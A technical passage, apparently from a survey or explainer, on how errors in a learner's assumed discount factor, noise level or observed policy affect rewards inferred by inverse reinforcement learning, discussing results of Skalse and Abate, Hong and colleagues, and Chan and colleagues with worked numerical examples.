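d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖.

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The three-state environment contains only one choice, so every reward that favours the detour normalises to the same reward, and every reward that favours the direct route normalises to its negative. Any two rewards that each favour one of the routes are therefore either 0 or 1 apart, whereas larger environments allow values in between.

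Under Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between rewards. They describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal, but orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. They also call 0.5 a very large distance, and they are right that a guarantee of 0.5 is worth very little. Any reward that expresses some preference is exactly 0.5 away from one that makes all policies equally good. A method could therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without observing any behaviour, by always inferring a reward that makes all policies equally good.

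The distance has a direct link to the harm that a wrong reward can do. Let J₁(π) be the average discounted total that policy π earns under R₁. Suppose someone switches from π₁ to π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. Judged by R₁, the loss (or *regret*) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: for any two rewards, there is some switch of this kind with a loss of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so a different choice would not rescue a model that fails badly under this one.

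EPIC, an older and widely used measure, has neither property. Skalse and Abate note that S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is almost 1, even though the change affects no policy's value. Under EPIC, all three standard models would fail condition 2 even with every parameter correct.

The bounds express regret as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. In the three-state environment, the best route is worth 9 and the worst, the direct route, is worth 8. An agent that takes the direct route by mistake therefore has the largest possible regret by this measure, but still collects eight ninths of the best possible return.

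STARC distance also depends on γₑ, the discount factor that someone uses to judge the inferred reward. This is because the first step in computing the distance uses potential shaping. The distance between the same two rewards can be 0 at one γₑ and 1 at another.

### From exact agreement to approximate agreement

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate's first theorem on the discount factor (Theorem 3.7) counts an inference as successful only if the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and uses no distance. The theorem applies to any behavioural model whose predicted policy stays the same under potential shaping with the model's own discount factor, which includes all three standard models. If γ̂ differs from γ, no such model is robust in this exact sense, except in environments with *trivial* dynamics, where an agent's actions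 never affect where it goes next.

Skalse and Abate found this surprising, given how arbitrarily designers choose discount factors. But a learner fails the test of exact agreement if it gets just one nearly tied choice wrong, even if it is right about everything else. Skalse and Abate acknowledged this, and wrote that if γ̂ and γ were close, the optimal policies and the ranking of policies "will presumably be *similar*". They left the question open and suggested re-examining the theorem with a distance between rewards.

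*Quantifying the Sensitivity* shows that a small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. By Theorem 4 of that paper, which covers the same class of models, if γ̂ ≠ γ, then f_γ̂ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ for any ε below 0.5. This holds for every γₑ and all non-trivial dynamics.

The theorem does not depend on the size of the error in γ̂, so a learner that assumes 0.900001 when the true value is 0.9 has no better guarantee than one that assumes 0.5. Skalse and Abate expect the result to hold for practically any model with exponential discounting, and they prove a parallel theorem for errors in the assumed dynamics.

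### Why the theorem holds

The proof relies on the fact that potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only at the discount factor used for the shaping. Take a state s that some policies visit more than others. (Such a state exists whenever the dynamics are not trivial.) Let the potential Φ be X in that state and 0 everywhere else, and shape a reward using γ̂. If someone then judges the result with γₑ, the shaping has changed the return of policy π by

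X × (γ̂ − γₑ) × n(π) + a constant,

where n(π) is the discounted number of times that π enters s, and the constant is the same for all policies. If γₑ equals γ̂, the first term vanishes and the ranking stays the same. If they differ by even a tiny amount, a large enough X makes this term outweigh everything else in the reward. The shaped reward then ranks policies mainly by how often they visit s. Changing the sign of X reverses that ranking.

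When γ̂ and γ differ, γₑ must differ from at least one of them, and the proof handles each case separately. The simplest examples are to judge the inferred reward by the demonstrator's own discount factor (γₑ = γ) or by the learner's (γₑ = γ̂).

**Judging by the demonstrator's γ.** Suppose that the demonstrator in the three-state environment is Boltzmann-rational with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the reward (0, 10, 8). The detour is worth 1 more than the direct route, so the log-odds of taking it (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 1, and the demonstrator takes it 73 percent of the time. A learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.91 accepts any reward (r₁, r₂, r₃) for which

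r₁ + 0.91 r₂ − r₃ = 1.

One solution is (0, 9.89, 8), which is very close to the truth. Another is (−182, 209.89, 8). Both reproduce the 73 percent exactly.

At γ = 0.9, the first solution makes the detour worth 8.90, more than the direct route's 8. The second makes the detour worth −182 + 0.9 × 209.89 = 6.90, so the direct route is better. The STARC distance from the true reward is 0 for the first solution and 1 for the second. The learner cannot tell from the behaviour which solution to return.

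The two solutions differ by potential shaping with Φ(s₁) = −200, which is twenty times as large in magnitude as the biggest number in the true reward. The potential has to be large because it affects the comparison between the routes only through the mismatch between the discount factors, which here shifts the comparison by 0.01 × 200 = 2. Reversing a preference of size D requires a potential larger in magnitude than D divided by the error in the discount factor. The table keeps the direct reward at 8 and shows the detour rewards at which the two routes tie at γ = 0.9. A reversal requires still more extreme values.

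| Assumed γ̂ | First leg | Second leg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −10 | 20 |
| 0.91 | −82 | 100 |
| 0.901 | −892 | 1,000 |
| 0.9001 | −8,992 | 10,000 |

As γ̂ approaches γ, the misleading rewards become more extreme but never disappear. The theorem puts no limit on the size of a reward, so it applies equally to all four rows.

The formal proof uses a reward R† that consists only of shaping with γ̂. The learner's model predicts the same policy for R† and −R†, because both are equivalent to a reward of zero at γ̂. At γ, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so their distance is 1 and the model violates condition 2 for every ε below 1.

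Condition 1 fails as well, so the problem is not confined to condition 2, which describes a learner whose model is correct. If some R₁ explains the demonstrator's behaviour, so does R₁ plus any multiple of R†. A large positive multiple brings the learner's answer close to R† in STARC distance, a large negative one brings it close to −R†, and the true reward cannot be near both.

This part of the proof uses only the gap between γ̂ and γₑ. The same failure can therefore occur when the learner knows the demonstrator's discount factor exactly but someone later uses the reward with a different one. Skalse and Abate concluded in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward carries over to a new discount factor, even without misspecification.

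**Judging by the learner's γ̂.** If we use γ̂ throughout, all the rewards the learner accepts under the noisy models rank policies identically, so it no longer matters which one the learner returns. However, demonstrators with very different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

A second demonstrator also has γ = 0.9, but its reward is (180, −190, 8). The detour is worth 180 − 0.9 × 190 = 9 to it, the same as to the demonstrator above, so both take the detour 73 percent of the time. At γ = 0.91, the detour is worth 9.1 under the first demonstrator's reward but 180 − 0.91 × 190 = 7.1 under the second's, which is less than the direct route's 8. Any reward that the learner accepts favours the detour at 0.91, so the learner is right about the first demonstrator but as wrong as possible about the second.

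The error formula for a wrong discount factor gives the same result. The second demonstrator's value in s₁ is −190, so the learner adds (γ − γ̂) × (−190), or 1.9, to the reward for the first leg, which raises the detour from 7.1 to 9. The distortion is proportional to both the error in γ̂ and V, and the definition of robustness puts no limit on the size of V.

In general, two true rewards that are 1 apart can lead to the same observed policy, so the learner has to give the same answer for both. By the triangle inequality, that answer is at least 0.5 away from one of them, which is the source of the theorem's 0.5. When γₑ differs from γ̂, the proof rules out any guaranteed error bound below 1.

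Large sums that nearly cancel occur in ordinary life, even if the second demonstrator's reward looks contrived. A borrower receives a large amount now and makes a slightly larger repayment later, and a small change in the discount factor can decide whether the loan is worth taking. The learner may not have made a serious mistake about this demonstrator, however, because a planner that uses the inferred reward together with γ̂ will recommend the detour, which the demonstrator usually chose.

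### What a missing guarantee means

The theorem would hold even if only one true reward in a billion led to a bad inference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in an appendix that a model can fail their definition and still lead to a good inference for most true rewards. They mention that one could get around this by restricting the rewards under consideration or by asking only about likely rewards.

The theorem also makes no assumption about the learner's selection rule, and many common rules would never select (−182, 209.89, 8). An analyst who fixes the reward for the first leg at zero and knows the direct route is worth 8 gets (0, 9.89, 8). A learner that picks the reward with the smallest sum of squares gets (0.354, 0.322, −0.354). Both rewards rank the two routes correctly at γ = 0.9.

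However, a selection rule cannot help with the demonstrator whose reward is (180, −190, 8), because the extreme numbers are in the true reward and the learner's answer looks reasonable. The analyst can rule this case out only by assuming something about what demonstrators want, and cannot confirm that assumption from the observed behaviour.

Skalse and Abate conclude that their results seriously challenge the use of IRL to find out what people want, and that analysts should use it cautiously and examine the inferred rewards carefully. This call for care follows from the theorem, but whether IRL is unreliable in practice depends on how often demonstrators and learners come near the extreme cases, and the theorem does not establish how often this happens.

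### Small errors in the observed behaviour

A learner usually has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a limited number of observed choices, so its estimated probabilities are slightly off even if the discount factor and the rest of the model are right. Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the policy can, in the worst case, be just as harmful as a small error in the discount factor.

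Skalse and Abate call g a *δ-perturbation* of f if the two models differ but, for every reward, produce policies at most δ apart. A model is robust to such perturbations if it is ε-robust to every one that satisfies condition 3. They show that this is equivalent to being *ε/δ-separating*, which means that whenever two rewards are more than ε apart, the model produces policies for them that are more than δ apart. If two very different rewards led to almost the same policy, a tiny error in the observed policy could make the learner mistake one reward for the other.

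By their Theorem 3, no continuous behavioural model has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0, when d is the STARC distance and the distance between policies behaves like ordinary straight-line distance. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are continuous. The optimality model is not, because a tiny change in the reward can switch the best action. But it still fails condition 2 for small ε, because rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently.

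The theorem holds because any reward that expresses a preference can be shrunk almost to zero. The shrunken reward and its negative are numerically close, so a continuous model gives them nearly the same policy. But they rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. For example, suppose that one Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 values the detour at 0.01 more than the direct route, and another values it at 0.01 less. The first takes the detour 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent. Each rate is a quarter of a percentage point from an even split, and an observer would need about 40,000 choices to reduce the standard error of the estimated rate to that size.

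Skalse and Abate show that excluding rewards close to zero doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward numerically large without changing the behaviour. In the three-state environment, the reward (−90, 100, 0) leaves someone with γ = 0.9 exactly indifferent between the routes, since −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. Raising or lowering the reward for the first leg by 0.01 produces the same 50.25 and 49.75 percent as before. The theorem holds for any set of rewards that includes all those of some fixed length.

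The counterexamples in this proof are much less alarming than a distance of 1 suggests. They involve demonstrators whose preferences are weak compared with the noise in their behaviour. If the learner gets such a preference backwards, the demonstrator in the example loses 0.01. STARC distance does not reflect how small this loss is, because normalisation removes the scale of the reward.

The theorem about the discount factor is not a special case of this one. A small change in γ can greatly alter the behaviour of a demonstrator whose rewards are large and nearly cancel. For the demonstrator with the reward (180, −190, 8), moving γ from 0.90 to 0.91 cuts the probability of the detour from 73 percent to 29 percent. The learner can also get a strong preference backwards. If the direct route gave −91 instead of 8, the demonstrator with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0 and 10 for the detour would prefer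 the detour by 100. At γ̂ = 0.91, some reward that fits this behaviour would still favour the direct route, but its potential would have to be about 10,000.

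## When does a small error do only small harm?

The counterexamples behind Skalse and Abate's theorems involve rewards that are huge, nearly cancel or barely matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that a slightly wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they consider such cases contrived. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward shrinks along with the error in the model.

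### A bound on the error in the reward

Hong and colleagues consider a learner that is given the reward except for a few parameters θ, such as the size of a prize. The learner picks the value θ̂ that makes the observed choices most probable under its model, and its error is the squared distance between θ̂ and the true value θ∗. They measure the error in the model by the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the demonstrator's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its probability under the model. It is zero when the two probabilities agree.

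One negative result applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any dataset and any model of the demonstrator, there is a possible demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet a learner that relies on the model will infer a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

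In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours high numbers when θ is near 1 and low numbers when θ is near 0. The true θ is near 0, but the demonstrator is irrationally attracted to a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees one action, at 1, and wrongly infers that θ is near 1. Narrowing the interval can bring the demonstrator arbitrarily close to the model. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to target exactly the actions in the data. A wrong discount factor would not normally produce such a narrow bias, because it changes the values of actions smoothly.

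The positive result assumes *strong log-concavity*: the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere, with curvature at least some c > 0. Hong and colleagues assume this of both the demonstrator's policy and the learner's model. With unlimited data, assuming it of the learner's model is enough, and proving the bound takes only a few steps.

Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the demonstrator's choices, where π̃ is the learner's model. The learner minimises L, so the curvature gives

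L(θ∗) ≥ L(θ̂) + (c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ∗‖².

L(θ) is also the sum of the demonstrator's own randomness, which does not depend on θ, and the KL divergence of the model at θ. A KL divergence is never negative, so L(θ∗) − L(θ̂) is at most the divergence at θ∗. Therefore

‖θ̂ − θ∗‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(demonstrator's policy ‖ model at θ∗).

This bound can be quite tight. Suppose the learner is given that instant coffee is worth 6 and that putting the pot on has no reward of its own, and has to infer the average reward for the waiting step, which it assumes is between 5 and 10. The true average is 9, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. If the learner assumes γ̂ = 0.89, the divergence is 0.0004 and c is 0.039, so the error can be at most 0.14. The learner infers 9.10, an error of 0.10.

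For a myopic demonstrator, one whose γ is below the learner's γ̂, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence directly. The same formula covers errors in the other direction:

KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ − γ̂| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ̂)],

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. The squared error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. However, this second bound is very loose. In the coffee example, with R_max = 10, it allows a divergence of 36, about 90,000 times the true figure. The resulting limit on the error in the reward is 43, although the learner has already confined the answer to a range of 5. The formula establishes that the error vanishes as γ̂ approaches γ, but it gives little idea of how large the error is at any particular γ̂.

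Strong log-concavity is also restrictive because it requires different values of θ to lead to different policies. If two values led to the same policy, every action would have to be more probable at their midpoint than at either value, which is impossible because probabilities add up to one. The assumption therefore rules out potential shaping. For example, if the coffee learner also had to infer a reward W for putting the pot on, every combination with the same W + γ̂F (where F is the reward for the waiting step) would fit equally well. The curvature along these combinations would be zero, so the bound would be infinite.

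Hong and colleagues argue that many natural policies satisfy the assumption, since raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. But they give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested these ideas in three gridworlds of 8 × 4 cells. The goal has a reward of θ = 3, a nearer waypoint has a reward of 1, and lava has no reward. The waypoint and the lava both trap the agent. Each move has a 30 percent chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner assumes a noisily optimal demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98, but the real demonstrator has a lower discount factor and so is more drawn to the waypoint. The learner chooses among 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. To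 remove sampling error, Hong and colleagues computed how often the demonstrator visits each state instead of simulating a dataset.

In the plots for all three gridworlds, the squared error in θ was small when the two policies were close, and it grew less than proportionally with the distance between them. The pattern was the same when the demonstrator underestimated the chance of unintended moves.

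This is direct evidence about the discount factor, but the test was mild. The learner knew where the rewards were and had to infer only one number, so it could not make the mistakes that shaping allows. Since θ had to lie between 1 and 4, the squared error could not exceed 4. The learner's γ̂ was also always too high, which does less harm than a γ̂ that is too low in the simple delay examples.

The other experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here θ is the horizontal position of the pad. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game. For each condition, the learner received ten datasets of 10,000 observations. Again, when the policies differed only slightly, the errors in θ were small.

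Hong and colleagues collected human data from ten people playing a version with simpler controls, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a near-optimal model, and its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as it mixed in more of the human policy.

None of the Lunar Lander experiments varied the discount factor. The human experiment also improved the model in an unusually favourable way, by adding the policy that the model was supposed to match. A slightly better guess at γ, by contrast, is not guaranteed to bring the model closer to human behaviour as a whole, because other errors in the model may have been offsetting the error in γ.

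### A myopic demonstrator taken for a rational one

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied larger mistakes and found much more harm. They simulated biased demonstrators, since nobody knows the true rewards of real people. Some were myopic because they used a low discount factor, and others because they planned only a few steps ahead. The main tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The environment's discount factor was 0.99, and the learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour.

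The learner started with a prior over the candidate rewards and updated it by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally assigned to the true reward. When the learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be so poor that it would have scored better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

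One of their gridworlds shows how this happens with myopia. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead moves toward a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to affect the plan. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

The damage in the earlier tests came from the mismatch between the demonstrator and the model, not from myopia itself. A short-sighted demonstrator can even be easier to learn from if the learner knows the planning horizon. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a learner that knew nothing would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. Observing a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.383, because the driver merged in much the same way under every reward. Observing a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690, about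 as good as ruling out two of the four candidates. This driver would leave the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, which revealed the preference.

Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Even a learner that mixed up the two kinds of myopia did better. An analyst who knows that people are short-sighted but has only a rough estimate of their discount factor should therefore probably use it instead of assuming that they are patient.

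The contrast with Hong and colleagues comes partly from how the two papers measure error, because log loss does not depend on how close a wrong answer is to the truth. Suppose the coffee learner with γ̂ = 0.89 has only two candidates for the average reward of the waiting step, 9 (the truth) and 9.1, and considers them equally likely at first. After 10,000 observed choices, it will typically favour 9.1 by about 56 to 1. Its log loss will have risen from 0.69 under the prior to about 4, although its preferred answer is off by only 0.1. Under a wrong model, more data can make a learner more confident in an answer that is slightly wrong. In the random problems, however, each reward parameter could take only four values, so many of the errors there were probably larger than this.

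### Does a small distance between rewards mean anything?

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the results of Hong and colleagues. They argue that the squared distance between rewards is a poor measure of how much they differ in practice, that there is rarely a unique best-fitting reward, and that strong log-concavity is "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

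The three-state environment illustrates the first objection. The true reward is again (0, 10, 8), with γ = 0.9. The reward (−90, 110, 8) ranks the routes in the same order as the true reward, although the squared distance between the two is 18,100. The reward (0, 8.8, 8) reverses that order at a squared distance of only 1.44.

But only the second of these cases could undermine an upper bound. A measure that exaggerates harmless differences makes a bound harder to prove, though a small value is still informative. In the second case, if no inferred reward is off by more than δ, the discounted total of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γₑ) under any dynamics. Switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γₑ). A numerically small error can reverse the ranking of all policies only if their values differ little. In the example, the reversal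 loses 1 out of 9, even though the STARC distance is 1.

Hong and colleagues measure distance between parameters, but they acknowledge that a small change in a parameter may cause a large change in the reward.

A stronger objection is that Hong and colleagues assume a single value of θ fits best, and call identifiability an orthogonal question. For the discount factor, the two questions are closely linked. When the inferred reward is judged by the demonstrator's γ, the worst failures in Skalse and Abate's theorem arise because a learner with a wrong γ̂ accepts many rewards that rank policies differently under γ. Assuming a unique fit rules out those failures. That assumption is reasonable when the analyst knows the reward apart from one or two numbers, as in the gridworlds, but false when every state and action may have its own reward.

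Log-concavity is easier to check if only the learner's model has to satisfy it, because the analyst has that model and can calculate its curvature over the plausible range of θ. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

### How both results can be true

The hopeful and the pessimistic results answer different questions. One concerns a given demonstrator, and the other concerns all possible demonstrators at once.

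Take a fixed true reward, an MCE demonstrator and a learner that correctly assumes that some reference action has zero reward in every state. Let V be the demonstrator's value function and v the learner's, and let P₀ be the transition probabilities under the reference action. Subtracting one value equation from the other gives

v − V = (γ̂ − γ)(I − γ̂ P₀)⁻¹ P₀ V.

Putting this into the formulas for the two rewards gives

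R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) = (v − V)(s) − γ̂ E[(v − V)(s')] − (γ̂ − γ) E[V(s')].

Adding a constant to V leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so only the spread of V matters. Bounding each term then yields

|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ |γ − γ̂| × (max V − min V) / (1 − γ̂).

In the training-course example, the learner's error equals this limit. The person's true disutility from the course is 14.5, and the values of the trained and untrained states differ by 16.1. The error is 8.0 at γ̂ = 0.8, 1.5 at 0.89 and 0.16 at 0.899.

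The STARC distance between R̂ and R therefore also shrinks to zero, unless the true reward makes all policies equally good, in which case any error can create a preference where the demonstrator has none. If the aim is only to rank policies at the demonstrator's own γ, the selection rule doesn't have to be true, as long as the reward it selects changes smoothly with γ̂. This is because every reward that fits a noisy model at γ̂ = γ ranks policies correctly. Under the optimality model, the learned reward can change abruptly with γ̂.

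The room for error differs between demonstrators. The table shows four demonstrators in the three-state environment, all with γ = 0.9, a reward of 8 for the direct route and a total value of 9 for the detour. The learner knows the rewards for the first leg and the direct route, and infers the reward for the second leg.

| First leg | Second leg | The learner ranks the routes correctly at γ = 0.9 if |
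|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | γ̂ has any value between 0 and 1 |
| 180 | −190 | γ̂ is above 0.8948 |
| 1,719 | −1,900 | γ̂ is above 0.8995 |
| 17,109 | −19,000 | γ̂ is above 0.89995 |

For each demonstrator, the answer is right if γ̂ is close enough to the true discount factor. But the list of demonstrators can be infinite, and no single margin of error is small enough for all of them. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires such a margin.

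The bound of Hong and colleagues has the same limitation because it depends on R_max. If rewards can be ten times as large, the bound allows ten times as much divergence, and if rewards have no limit, it provides no guarantee. The two sets of theorems are consistent, and the practical disagreement is about which rewards an analyst can reasonably exclude.

### What an analyst gains by excluding rewards

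Excluding some rewards in advance can remove the troublesome cases, but Skalse and Abate point out that the analyst has to make sure not to exclude the true reward.

The simplest restriction is that a single known transition gives a positive reward and everything else gives zero. All such rewards are multiples of one another, so at any given discount factor they rank policies the same way, and a wrong γ̂ can change only the size of the inferred reward. But a learner restricted this way cannot represent a trade-off between two goals. With the true reward (0, 10, 8), a learner that allows a reward only on the second leg correctly ranks the detour above the direct route. If the second leg later starts to fail one time in five, the detour is worth 7.2 and the direct route 8, but the learner still ranks the detour higher.

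A broader class consists of rewards that depend only on the current state. Here, shaping is possible only if all the actions in a state lead to the same average potential. If the actions are varied enough, only a constant potential meets this condition. A learner with a wrong γ̂ (above zero) can still fit the behaviour exactly, by inferring R(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s) plus a constant. Since the spread of V is at most the spread of R divided by 1 − γ, the spread of the error is at most a fraction

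|γ − γ̂| / [γ̂ (1 − γ)]

of the spread of the true rewards, however large those are. With γ = 0.9 and γ̂ = 0.91 that is 11 percent.

In a given environment with varied enough actions, the only state-only rewards that make all policies equally good are constant ones. The gap between the best and worst policies is therefore at least some fixed fraction of the spread of the rewards. A small enough error in γ̂ then keeps the STARC distance below any chosen limit for all state-only rewards at once, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to this class.

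The guarantee can still be weak. With γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.98, the fraction is 102 percent, so the error may be as large as the rewards. A small distance also does not mean that the learner gets every choice right. If a borrower can refuse repayment, the stakes of that decision are so high that the distance may be small even though the learner is wrong about whether the person should borrow.

The restriction to rewards for states is false if people also care about what they do. Suppose the effort of putting the pot on has a reward of −2 for the coffee drinker. Putting the pot on is then worth 6.1 in total. A learner that has the right γ but allows no reward for actions infers 6.8 for the waiting step instead of 9. It would therefore underestimate how much the person would like someone else to make the coffee.

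Analysts may also prefer *sparse* rewards, in which most values are zero. This works well against shaping, which usually adds rewards in many places. It can also reveal a wrong discount factor. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 is walking towards a reward of 10 and can give up at any point for a reward of zero. The log-odds of carrying on are 9 when the reward is one step away and 7.29 when it is three steps away. A learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.8 can match the 9 with a reward of 11.25, but then predicts 5.76 instead of 7.29. It can fit both only by adding rewards along the way, which makes the inferred reward less sparse.

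Sparsity limits how many rewards are non-zero, but not how large they are. In the three-state environment, a learner with γ̂ = 0.91 may observe log-odds of 1 in favour of the detour and explain them with the reward (−100, 110.99, 0), which has two non-zero numbers. At γ = 0.9 this reward favours the direct route. The learner needs to look for the sparsest reward that fits, or limit the size of the rewards as well. A size limit excludes the most extreme potentials, but also any demonstrator whose true rewards are large and nearly cancel.

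Shehab and colleagues define simplicity differently, for rewards that change over time. They look for the smallest number of basic patterns that can be combined to give the reward at every step, without knowing the patterns in advance. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which they approximate with an easier convex problem. They assume γ is known. If γ̂ is wrong, the learner may need extra patterns that correspond to nothing the demonstrator wants. If the true reward isn't simple, the learner can instead leave out something that matters.

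A prior can make extreme rewards improbable without excluding them, and Skalse and Abate describe how to get a guarantee from such a prior. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner returns a reward from that set whenever one fits. If the model is ε-robust on the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a single choice between two options, the probability that a wrong γ̂ does harm is easy to calculate under a given prior. Suppose that the rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, that the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and that someone uses γ̂ to compare the inferred ranking of the options with the true one.

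| Choice | γ | γ̂ | Demonstrators misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour or direct route | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.16% |
| Detour or direct route | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8% |
| Detour or direct route | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| A reward now or one after 50 steps | 0.99 | 0.98 | 6.2% |

The scale of the normal distribution makes no difference. In the first row, the learner gets about one demonstrator in 600 wrong, even though the worst-case theorem applies to this environment. In the last row, the error in the discount factor is also 0.01, but the long delay makes mistakes nearly forty times as common.

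These percentages depend on the assumption that rewards are independent, which is false for many real decisions. For example, a loan's repayment is roughly proportional to the sum borrowed. A prior that draws the two amounts separately gives far too little weight to borrowers, whose choices are among the most sensitive to a small error in γ̂.

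## Which parameters and which behavioural models tolerate error better?

A learner can misjudge a demonstrator's noise level by a factor of ten and still rank every policy correctly. A correct ranking is no longer guaranteed if the discount factor is off by 0.01 or a transition probability is off by one percentage point. The three behavioural models also differ in how much irregular behaviour they tolerate.

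### The noise level

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has noise parameter β and the learner assumes β̂. The exponent in the demonstrator's choice rule is

β Q∗(s, a) = β̂ × (β/β̂) Q∗(s, a),

and (β/β̂)Q∗ is the Q-function of the reward (β/β̂)R. Apart from shaping and S'-redistribution, the learner therefore infers the true reward multiplied by β/β̂. In the MCE model, dividing the demonstrator's objective by α shows that the policy depends only on R/α, so a learner that assumes α̂ infers (α̂/α)R. In both cases the error only rescales the reward, and the ranking of policies survives.

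Skalse and Abate prove this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and show that it holds even if the true β or α depends on the reward. The inference is therefore unharmed if a person concentrates harder when they care more about the outcome. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate argue that many other models should behave the same way. If the policy in a continuous model did not depend on the scale of the reward, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the policy unchanged, so every reward would lead to the same policy as a reward of zero. The policy must therefore depend on the reward's scale if it carries any information about the reward, and a wrong noise parameter can then have the same effect as a wrong scale.

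The result assumes unlimited data, a reward the learner can freely rescale, and one noise level throughout. When any of these assumptions fails, a wrong β can matter.

An error in the scale β can leave the ranking of two options intact and still cause wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose an analyst knows that instant coffee is worth 6 to a coffee drinker and that putting the pot on has no reward in itself. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the pot are 2.1. A learner that assumes β̂ = 0.5 infers a difference in value of 4.2, and so an average reward of 11.3 for the waiting step instead of 9. It still ranks the pot above instant coffee, as the theorem guarantees. But if the pot started to boil over four times in ten, the average reward for waiting would fall to 5.4, while the learner would estimate it at 6.8. The learner would wrongly predict that the person would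 still favour the pot.

The link between noise and scale also appears in methods without β. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give the learner an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. The learner keeps every reward that is consistent with all the limits. A shortfall of 0.1 has no definite meaning until the analyst fixes the scale of the rewards, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one, and they note that any other scale requires different limits.

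### Too little data and too much confidence

With few observations, β̂ determines how much weight the learner gives to each choice. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the person values the pot 2 more than instant coffee or 2 less. The person actually values it 2 more and has a true β of 0.5, so they put the pot on 73 percent of the time. Over five mornings, they make instant coffee three times, which happens about one time in ten. A learner with the correct β then favours the wrong answer by 2.7 to 1. At β̂ = 1 it favours it by 7.4 to 1, and at β̂ = 5 by about 22,000 to 1.

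Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality β̂ rises. A β̂ that is too low only keeps the learner close to its prior. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. Many designers instead leave it at 1.

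In experiments with simulated people in gridworlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells, the learner chose among 1,000 candidate rewards after five pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, a learner that assumed β̂ = 1 did much worse than one that knew the true β. A learner that had estimated β from 20 earlier pieces of feedback, given while the person pursued a known reward, did about as well as one that knew the true value. Underestimating β did comparatively little damage.

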